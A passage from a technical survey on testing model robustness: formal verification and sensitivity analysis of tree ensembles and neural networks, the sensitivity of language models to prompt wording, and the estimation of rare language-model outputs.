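If $k = 100$ and 1 per cent of inputs are still attacks, the robust model could lose up to 48 points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit returns to 0.94 points. A lender therefore needs a good estimate of how common attacks are, and few have one. The calculation also favours robust training, since it assumes that attacks on a robust model succeed no more often than the model makes ordinary errors.

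Raff and colleagues add that attackers often have easier methods than adversarial examples. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could probably alter the written diagnosis instead. The researchers review eight reported cases and find that ordinary security measures would have dealt with most of them. One exception involved an antivirus program, which anyone could install and study at home. They also recommend that banks, governments and suppliers of models to other companies take the threat seriously.

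This argument is persuasive against making every model robust, but weaker against searching for adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues themselves defend such research as a way to find out what models have learned. A search takes far less compute than robust training and does not reduce the model's accuracy.

Adversarial search can also find defects that matter when nobody is attacking the model. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) tests two neural networks that engineers use to predict aircraft performance. One, trained on 1,338 periods of steady flight, predicts the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The other, trained on only 90 such periods, predicts the temperature of the wing's skin when the anti-icing system is on. An accuracy test on so little data would leave most operating conditions unchecked.

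Engineers supplied rules about which way a change in an input should move the prediction. For example, a heavier aircraft at the same speed generally needs a steeper angle to stay level. For each recorded flight, the program varied the inputs named in a rule and searched for the change that moved the prediction furthest in the wrong direction. It held the other inputs constant to within sensor error, and allowed only combinations of altitude, speed and outside temperature that the aircraft could encounter. A prediction failed if it moved the wrong way by more than a tolerance the engineers had set.

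The search exposed violations in both networks. Each violation is a wrong prediction, or a pair of predictions of which at least one is wrong, under conditions that a real flight could meet. A version of the search modelled on how birds flock found far more violations than either an evolutionary search or random sampling. The count alone is a poor measure of how bad a network is, because many violations can come from one faulty region. The evolutionary search found fewer examples, but retraining on them improved the network's predictions more.

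The critics' point applies best to searches that can change thousands of pixels independently, since ordinary noise would almost never produce the same pattern. For tabular data, the analyst can check whether the fault could occur without an attacker. She takes each row the search returned, varies one field at a time to see how far the fault extends, and counts the past customers whose records fall inside that region or would enter it after a common typing error.

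## Verification and counting: proving that no swing exists, or measuring how many do

A search that finds no unstable prediction has tried only some of the permitted inputs. If a customer's row has 23 fields with ten possible values each, there are $10^{23}$ possible rows, and a computer that scored a million rows a second would need about three billion years to try them all. A verification program checks whole sets of inputs at once. It takes a model and a claim, for example that no change of up to 200 dollars in the latest payment reverses the model's decision about a certain customer. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

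A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but not complete. An adversarial search can return a counterexample but never a proof, so it isn't complete either.

### How thresholds cut the input space into boxes

Tree ensembles are the easiest models to reason about in this way. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, a television show recommender with two trees and three features, each between 0 and 30. The model adds the trees' outputs, and a positive total means yes.

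- Tree one: if $f_1$ is below 10, the output is 0.1 when $f_2$ is below 5 and 1.1 otherwise. If $f_1$ is 10 or more, the output is 1.2 when $f_3$ is below 10 and 1.1 otherwise.
- Tree two: if $f_2$ is below 3, the output is −1.2 when $f_3$ is below 15 and 0.6 otherwise. If $f_2$ is 3 or more, the output is 10 when $f_1$ is below 7 and −10 otherwise.

Each feature has two thresholds, which divide its range into three segments. Together they cut the input space into 27 boxes, and the total is constant inside each box. These are the nine boxes with $f_3$ between 10 and 15:

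| | $f_1$ below 7 | $f_1$ from 7 to 10 | $f_1$ 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_2$ below 3 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| $f_2$ from 3 to 5 | 10.1 | −9.9 | −8.9 |
| $f_2$ 5 or more | 11.1 | −8.9 | −8.9 |

An analyst can learn every prediction this model can make by running it once in each of the 27 boxes. But an ensemble with 23 features and ten thresholds on each has $11^{23}$ boxes, or about $9 \times 10^{23}$, so she needs a way to rule out most of them without running the model in each one.

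### Searching the boxes with a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, in which some variables must be whole numbers. In 2016, Alex Kantchelian, J. D. Tygar and Anthony Joseph showed how to write a tree ensemble in this form, and several later tools adapt their encoding. To find the largest change in the recommender's total when only $f_1$ varies, the analyst sets up the program as follows:

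1. For each threshold, create a variable that is 1 if the input is below it and 0 otherwise. Any value below 7 is also below 10, so the variable for 7 must not exceed the variable for 10.
2. For each leaf, create a variable between 0 and 1. In each tree, these variables must add up to 1.
3. Link leaves to thresholds. In tree one, for example, the variables of the two leaves under "$f_1$ below 10" must add up to the variable for that threshold.
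4. Multiply each leaf variable by the leaf's output and add up the results to get the model's total.
5. Make two copies of everything, one for each input, and require the threshold variables for $f_2$ and $f_3$ to be equal in both copies.
6. Maximise the first total minus the second.

Solvers use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and calculates an upper limit on the change in each. If we consider the two trees separately, $f_1$ can change tree one's output by at most 1.1 and tree two's by at most 20, so no change can exceed 21.1. We then split the problem by whether the first input has $f_1$ below 7. If it does, tree one's output is never higher for the first input than for the second, so the limit is 20. Otherwise, tree two's output is never higher for the first input, so the limit is 1.1. The table already contains a change of 20, from 10.1 to −9.9, and neither case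 allows a larger one, so 20 is the maximum. Real solvers calculate their limits by letting the whole-number variables take fractional values, but they also discard any case whose limit is no higher than a change already found.

If the analyst stops the solver early, she still has the best pair found so far, but she can't be sure that no other pair has a larger swing.

### Searching for glitches

A glitch involves three inputs, so Vikriti, the search tool of Chandra and colleagues, uses three copies of the variables. The largest glitch may be far from the largest change. In the middle column of the table, the total goes from −1.1 to −9.9 and back to −8.9 as $f_2$ passes 3 and then 5. The smaller jump is 1.0 over a distance of 2, which gives a magnitude of about 0.5, the highest anywhere in this model. The fall of 20 recovers by at most 1.1 over a distance of 3, so its magnitude is below 0.4.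 (Vikriti also requires the decision to reverse and then reverse back, which neither of these does.)

Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Anyone can check a proposed glitch by running the model three times. But no known method quickly finds a glitch or rules one out for every ensemble, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This result concerns the hardest cases, and trained models are often easier.

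According to Chandra and colleagues, Vikriti could usually handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, with hundreds of features, within about 1.5 hours. In tests on 15 models with a limit of 5,000 seconds, it found a glitch of magnitude at least 0.001 in 14 of them, but it ran out of time on five when it had to find the largest glitch and prove that it was the largest.

For one model of the ijcnn1 data, Vikriti found glitches in 12 of the 22 features and proved that the other ten had none of magnitude 0.001 or more, which no sampling method could do. It took about half a minute per feature. The running time depended heavily on the solver. On a small diabetes model, the mixed-integer solver needed less than a second per feature, while a general logic solver needed 19 minutes.

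### Sensitivity to chosen features

Ahmad and colleagues study a different question, which they call sensitivity. Choose a set $F$ of features and a margin $p$. A model is sensitive to $F$ if there are two inputs $x$ and $x'$ such that

$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for every } j \notin F, \qquad f(x) \ge 0.5 + p, \qquad f(x') \le 0.5 - p .$$

*Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, gives an example of two loan applicants, both 25-year-old men, who differ only in their spending (55,000 and 50,000). The model confidently approves one and confidently refuses the other.

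The margin excludes borderline cases. In the television example, raising $f_3$ from 14 to 17 can move the total from −1.1 to 0.7, which reverses the decision but changes the probability only from 0.25 to 0.67. Raising $f_1$ from 6 to 8 can move the total from 10.1 to −9.9, which drops the probability from almost 1 to almost 0.

Most earlier verification work deals with local robustness, where the verifier takes one given input and checks whether any input within a small distance of it gets a different decision. A proof for one applicant does not apply to the next. In a sensitivity problem, neither input is given. The verifier looks for any two inputs that differ only in the chosen features, by any amount, and get different decisions. A proof that a model is not sensitive to gender therefore covers every possible applicant, but the verifier has to search the whole input space to get it.

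Whether a sensitive pair is a fault depends on which feature changes and by how much. A single pair is evidence of unequal treatment if the feature is a protected attribute such as gender. But a lender wants income to affect the decision, so a large change in income should sometimes turn a confident refusal into a confident approval. If the feature is income or spending, the analyst should also limit how much it can change.

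The tool of Ahmad and colleagues, SensPB, works with whole numbers. It multiplies every leaf's output by a precision factor and rounds the result in whichever direction makes a sensitive pair easier to find. If it finds no pair, there is none. If it finds one, the pair may fall slightly short of the margin. For an ensemble of 100 trees at the settings they used, a pair that should reach a probability of 0.65 might reach only 0.63, so it is worth running the model on every pair the tool returns. (Ahmad and colleagues call the first of these guarantees completeness and the second approximate soundness, because they judge the tool as a finder of faults, which is complete if it misses none.)

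SensPB took about five and a half minutes per feature on a 60-tree ijcnn1 model. On a 100-tree model of particle collisions, it averaged 20 minutes per feature, and at least one feature reached the one-hour limit.

Finding a sensitive pair is hard even when each tree tests only one threshold, as *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves. The proof uses the puzzle of whether some numbers in a list add up to a target, for example whether some of 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. Each number has its own tree, which returns that number if its yes-or-no feature is on and 0 if it is off. A last tree returns −10.5 if a further feature is on and −11.5 if it is off. Switching that last feature on changes the total from negative to positive only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. A fast method for finding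 sensitive pairs would therefore also solve this puzzle for any list of numbers, which is an NP-complete problem.

### Pairs that resemble real data

A solver that searches for any sensitive pair may return an unrealistic one. In an example from Varshney and colleagues, a model that classifies handwritten digits labels one image 3 and the other 8, but both are meaningless blobs. In a more useful pair, both images look like a 3 and differ in 20 pixels, and the model confidently labels the second one 8.

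Their tool, SViM, finds such pairs in two ways. It can give each segment of a feature a probability equal to the share of data points in it, multiply these probabilities across the features, and look for the sensitive pair with the highest product. A linear program cannot multiply variables, so the tool adds logarithms instead. Multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent, so this method works less well when they are closely related. The tool can also use a separate solver to look for up to 1,500 combinations of ranges, on at most three features each, that contain no data point, and then exclude them from the search.

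The table shows the average distance between the data and the region that contains the sensitive pair.

| Search | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No use of the data | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 |
| Most probable pair | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

With both methods, the result was closer to the data than the plain search's result in about 86 per cent of comparisons and further away in about 12 per cent. But if the solver excludes empty boxes and finds no sensitive pair elsewhere, the proof does not cover anyone inside those boxes. A box that is empty in this year's records may contain a customer next year.

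SViM is also faster than the earlier tools. In 1,290 tests with a one-hour limit each, it always finished, whereas SensPB ran out of time in 205 and a plain mixed-integer encoding in 153. Much of the gain comes from leaves that cancel out of the difference between the two inputs' totals. If no threshold on the way to a leaf involves a feature that can change, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. In practice, such leaves are a large share of the total. Varshney and colleagues describe the tool as handling up to 800 trees of depth 8, but none of the models in their benchmark list had both. The models with 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and those of depth 8 had 60 trees.

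### Counting the sensitive regions

An analyst who finds one sensitive pair still doesn't know whether the model has one sensitive region or thousands. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the sensitive boxes. Their tool, XCount, classifies a box as sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across at most $d$ thresholds, leads to another box whose raw output differs by more than $G$. In the television model, with $f_1$ as the chosen feature, $d = 1$ and $G = 15$, a box is sensitive if $f_1$ is below 10 and $f_2$ is 3 or more, so 12 of the 27 boxes are sensitive.

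XCount avoids listing the boxes one by one:

1. List all pairs of settings of the chosen features that are at most $d$ thresholds apart.
2. For each pair, fix the chosen features at the two settings and cut away the branches of each tree that no input can now reach.
3. Combine the trees into a decision diagram, a compact graph that gives the difference between the two outputs for every combination of the remaining thresholds.
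4. Mark the combinations where the difference exceeds $G$ and count them from the graph.
5. Merge the results for all the pairs. The same box can be sensitive in several pairs, so adding the counts would count it more than once. XCount draws random samples from each set of boxes, removes repeats, and estimates the size of the union from the sample.

The user chooses the permitted error and the confidence. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10 per cent of the true count with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Where an exact count was available, 99 per cent of the estimates were within 10 per cent of it.

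Counting is much harder than finding one example. Naik and colleagues tried 3,194 instances from ten data sets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. They allowed 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each instance. XCount finished 1,552 of them, just under half, and the best general-purpose counting program finished 721. XCount finished fewer than half of the instances when the ensemble had more than about 400 thresholds.

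The count also measures the share of boxes that are sensitive, not the probability that a user falls in one. In the television model, 44 per cent of the boxes are sensitive, but they fill only 30 per cent of the input space. If one user in a hundred has $f_1$ below 10, those boxes contain at most 1 per cent of the users. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. With the settings above, an estimate of 0.9 per cent or less would meet that requirement with at least 90 per cent confidence, but only if the 1 per cent refers to boxes. The share of applicants could be far higher or far lower, and the bank would have to calculate it from its own records.

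An extra threshold can change the count even if it changes no prediction, because it splits boxes in two. So when Naik and colleagues compared models, they divided the input space at the thresholds of all the models combined. They used this method to study L1 regularisation, a training penalty proportional to the absolute size of the leaves' outputs. On the Adult census data set, they trained models of six sizes at four penalty strengths and counted the sensitive boxes for 13 features. Stronger penalties generally gave fewer sensitive boxes and hardly changed accuracy.

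This fits their hypothesis that overfitting makes a model more sensitive, but part of the effect may arise because the penalty shrinks the leaves' outputs and the gap $G$ stayed at 0.5. If every output shrank by a tenth, so would every difference between two totals, and fewer of them would exceed 0.5 even though the model ranked everyone in the same order. Setting the gap as a fraction of each model's output range would help separate the two explanations.

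### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network has no thresholds on its inputs, so verifiers calculate a range that must contain its output. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. Its score is $s = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$, and a positive score means yes. At $x = 0$ the score is 1.5, and we want to prove that it stays positive when $x$ changes by up to 1.

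Interval arithmetic carries the input range through the network. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, each hidden unit is between 0 and 1, so the score is between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are sound but do not settle the claim, because they include negative scores. The true minimum is 0.5. The computed minimum is lower because the calculation allows both hidden units to be 1 at once, which no single $x$ can produce.

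Branch and bound solves the problem by splitting the range of $x$ at zero. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and the score is also at least 0.5. The method is complete for this kind of network because the score is a linear function once we know which hidden units are at zero. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided units could produce $2^{300}$ cases.

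Better bounds reduce the need to split. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These limits add up to 1 for every $x$, so we can prove that the score is at least 0.5 without splitting. Linear bound propagation uses this idea, carrying such formulas through the network instead of plain ranges.

A Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee for every input at once. The usual method finds the most that each layer can stretch a change, then multiplies these factors together. In the small network, the first layer turns a change of 1 in $x$ into a pair of changes with combined length $\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units cannot increase this length, but the last layer can stretch it by another factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. At $x = 0$, this guarantees that the decision stays the same for any change smaller than $1.5/2 = 0.75$. The true Lipschitz constant is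 1, and the true distance to the boundary is 1.5. The error grows with depth. If the method overstates the stretch by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the bound is 1,024 times too high.

Loose bounds are one reason why proved robustness is lower than robustness measured by attacks. In 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues proved that their model's predictions stayed correct for about 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images under any change of up to 8/255 per pixel. The model's ordinary accuracy was only about 53 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent under AutoAttack, more than twice the proved figure. Some of that gap may be instability that the attacks failed to find, but much of it comes from the difficulty of proving robustness for more accurate networks.

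### Randomised smoothing

Bounds that follow each layer are hard to apply to large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions. In its standard form, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a majority vote replaces the original classifier. The program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

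$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote.

This is Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula with $\mu = 1 - p$. For the vote, the formula is a guarantee for a boundary of any shape, because moving the image a given distance takes at least as many votes from the winning label when the boundary is flat as when it has any other shape.

The program can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct vote for 49 per cent of test images against perturbations of length 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image,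 changes each number by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

### What the verification competition measures

Researchers compare verifiers for neural networks at a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each instance consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The benchmarks include small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, a vision transformer, and the image classifier VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters.

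α,β-CROWN took first place. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and also uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points even if it settled only a few instances, so the ranking does not show how many α,β-CROWN settled. A network's inclusion in the benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that anyone can verify a network of that size.

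A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. A team that guessed would need to be right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, they run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept it only if it works. A false proof would therefore earn full points if no other tool refuted it.

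Rounding makes even this check difficult. Most verifiers analyse the network using exact real numbers, but a computer runs it with limited precision. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle they could count both a proof and a counterexample of the same claim as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on how the software does the arithmetic.

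### The limits of a proof

A proof covers only the perturbations in the stated set. Even if no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the model's label for an image, a change of 9/255 might. Rotating the image by two degrees might too, since it can change many pixels by far more than 8/255. A wider set is not always better, because it can include images whose correct label has changed, as with Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits.

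With customer data, the analyst can often choose a set of inputs that matches a real concern, such as every payment within 200 dollars of the recorded one, with the other fields fixed. When only one field varies, she can check a tree ensemble without a solver by running the model once in each segment of the range between the trees' split points. The proof applies only to that customer, and she has to repeat the check if the bank retrains the model.

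## Sensitivity of language models to wording

The input to a language model is a prompt, a text that the model processes as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can list every way of asking a question, whereas an analyst can list every payment within 200 dollars of a recorded one. There is also no agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

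### Small changes to a text

The number of edits between two prompts is a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. Changing one letter turns "the payment is now due" into "the payment is not due", while two prompts that ask for the same thing may share few words. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each query in a test set, then checked and corrected them by hand. On average, the number of word edits needed to turn one version of a query into another was 72 per cent of their length.

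Researchers therefore call a change small if it preserves the meaning, and someone has to check that it does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) require that the expected answer stay the same and that the prompt keep all the information needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every type of change, and three experts check samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8 per cent of the judged cases, nothing crucial was missing. These requirements guard against the problem with Tramèr and colleagues' digits, where the change altered the correct label. They are harder to apply to a request with no single right answer, such as one for a poem.

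### Separating wording from chance

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program that runs it usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each prompt has a whole distribution of possible answers. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_w$ be the probability of a correct answer to wording $w$. For a single question, the variance of $Y$ over random wordings and random draws is

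$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_w(p_w) + \mathbb{E}_w[p_w(1-p_w)] .$$

Wording contributes $\mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)$ to the variance in correctness, where $p_w$ is the probability of a correct answer with wording $w$, and chance contributes the rest. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time however we phrase it, so wording contributes nothing. If we ask once in each of two wordings, exactly one answer will be right 32 per cent of the time, and we could easily mistake this for an effect of wording.

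The remedy is to collect several answers to each wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe a creature from another planet, compares a baseline prompt with five rewordings and collects ten responses from each model to each rewording. Ten answers to a single question still leave a lot of noise. If a model gives a particular answer 80 per cent of the time, the rate measured from ten responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so measured rates of 70 and 90 per cent for two wordings are weak evidence of a difference.

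An analyst can also make the program always pick the most likely token. This removes the random draws, but it creates a decision boundary, so a rewording that barely changes the distribution of answers can still flip a borderline answer.

### What the tests change and what they report

Some tests change only a prompt's formatting, for example by writing "ANSWER -" instead of "Answer:". In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) summarise such a test by its spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Paraphrase tests reword the request, and Cao and colleagues report the mean, best and worst results over all versions of each query.

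Other tests reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, which can change a model's average accuracy. Still others add irrelevant material, such as quotation marks or an emotional phrase. For each kind of addition, Romanou and colleagues report how much the most damaging change lowers accuracy compared with the original prompt.

The mean and spread of accuracy across wordings can miss changes in individual answers that a worst-case score reflects. Suppose that, of 100 questions, a model gets the first 90 right with one wording and the last 90 right with another. Its mean accuracy is 90 per cent and the spread is zero, yet 20 answers change between right and wrong. The worst-case score, which counts only the questions the model gets right with both wordings, is 80 per cent.

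A worst-case score for each question also falls when answers vary by chance. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time under every wording, and its answers are independent, it will answer all of eleven wordings correctly only about 9 per cent of the time. With such random variation, the worst result across eleven wordings is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the worst of eleven answers to the same wording.

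### Early results on formats and paraphrases

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar for prompt layouts, with rules for which separators, spaces, capitals and numbering styles can replace one another. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested several models, including the LLaMA-2 family. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 percentage points. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B.

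Testing many formats on every item is expensive, so the search program FormatSpread tests one format at a time on a small batch of items. It uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, favouring formats that could be the best (or the worst) given the results so far. With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats, and a largest spread of 56. The search cost under 10 dollars per task on average.

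Format also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Cao and colleagues studied open-ended requests. They had GPT-4 Turbo estimate the percentage chance that the tested model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, so 50 means equal quality. The table gives the worst, average and best scores over the eleven versions of each query, averaged over all queries.

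| Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |

The larger Llama models had better averages, but the gaps between their best and worst results were not smaller. For Llama-2-70B the gap was 45 points, or 2.9 times the standard deviation between versions. Eleven draws from a bell curve would span about 3.2 standard deviations on average, so the gap seems to reflect ordinary variation among all the versions rather than one exceptionally bad wording.

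Users could not have avoided the bad versions by following general advice on phrasing, because the models agreed only weakly on which versions were better, with a coefficient of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the three Llama models had the same worst version in only 2 per cent of queries.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and describes a much larger study by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, which covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

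### Results for models from 2025

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) and six open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The table shows five of the eight. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in accuracy under the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
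|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to most of these models' scores, but errors in the text still lowered all of them. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical error. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 per cent. GPT-5 was tested at its minimal reasoning setting, so its results may not hold when it reasons at length. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions tidier and easier. People's own rewordings could lower scores more.

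Reasoning step by step only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop on three of the most damaging types of error, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Combining two changes can be far worse than either alone. Some pairs lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B on MMLU by about 45 per cent.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Small shifts in score can produce a figure this high, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap between two models with similar scores counts as a changed ranking.

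Romanou and colleagues also calculate what share of the variance in correctness comes from answers that change between versions of the same question. This share is roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these figures include any random variation in the answers and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

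The share can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. The changing answers make up 20 per cent of the variance. If the model then learns the 10 questions it always got wrong, the share rises to 53 per cent, although the same answers still change. The drop in accuracy or the number of changed answers is therefore better for comparing models of different ability.

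*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) separates the effect of wording from random variation more carefully. It tests whom or what a model would help first, such as a dog or a watercolour painting left out in the rain. The researchers collected four answers to each paraphrase and matched them with answers to the original. Across 262 pairs of prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its average choices. The paper warns that other rewordings may still have an effect.

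Even when average scores are stable across wordings, a small change in score can move a model across a pass mark. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models are reliable enough for routine tasks, using the original prompt and three neutral paraphrases with identical settings. It advises checking several wordings before relying on models that narrowly fail, because a result from a single prompt may not hold under another wording.

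*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports, from 132,000 prompt variations, that prompts with higher average scores are also more stable when their style changes. This may be partly because scores that average close to the maximum can't vary much.

### A fault in the model or in the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest as its choice, without letting the model answer freely. Another searches the written answer for a fixed pattern. If a new template leads a model to write "the second option", a program that looks for "B" will mark a correct answer wrong.

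One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always taking the most likely token. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates when answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers.

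Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models, where 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

When all seven models are included, the judge's correlations on these benchmarks are about 0.90 to 0.95, but three of the seven are stronger commercial models, which makes the order easier to preserve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the order of the four similar models still depended heavily on the template.

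This evidence weakens the early results on formatting, because Sclar and colleagues scored most of their tests by comparing option probabilities. Their spread of 76 points may therefore come partly from the scoring method. But a judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

Other evidence suggests that scoring methods alone do not explain the sensitivity to wording. Cao and colleagues used a language model as judge and still found large differences between paraphrases, but they measured the quality of open-ended answers, which can vary more than correctness.

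Hua and colleagues' human study gives more direct evidence. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the 300 questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 12 per cent for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48 per cent for GPQA Diamond. The models always chose the most likely token and people marked the answers, so neither random sampling nor a rigid scoring program can explain the changes. The researchers nevertheless interpret these results as evidence of stability.

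The two findings are compatible because gains and losses on different questions cancel in the average. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average accuracy is more stable than earlier work suggested, but the answer to a single difficult question may still be right or wrong depending on its wording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) argue in *POSIX* that people generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark results.

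Format failures can also matter in practice. If a company's software looks for "B" in a model's reply and rewording the prompt makes the model write "the second option", the software fails even though a human judge would accept the answer.

### Estimating rare outputs

Testing a dozen wordings reveals little about an output that appears once in a hundred million prompts. Under the $3/N$ rule, it would take 300 million runs without the output to show that it is rarer than that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared faster ways to estimate such probabilities, using small models with one, two or four layers. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently at random, for example from English words or Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

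The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ under which the rare output is more common. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input $x$, each input drawn from $q$ that produces the output counts as $p(x)/q(x)$, and all others count as zero. The estimate is the average of these values. Suppose a tenth of the inputs from $q$ produce the output, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times less likely under $p$ than under $q$. The estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

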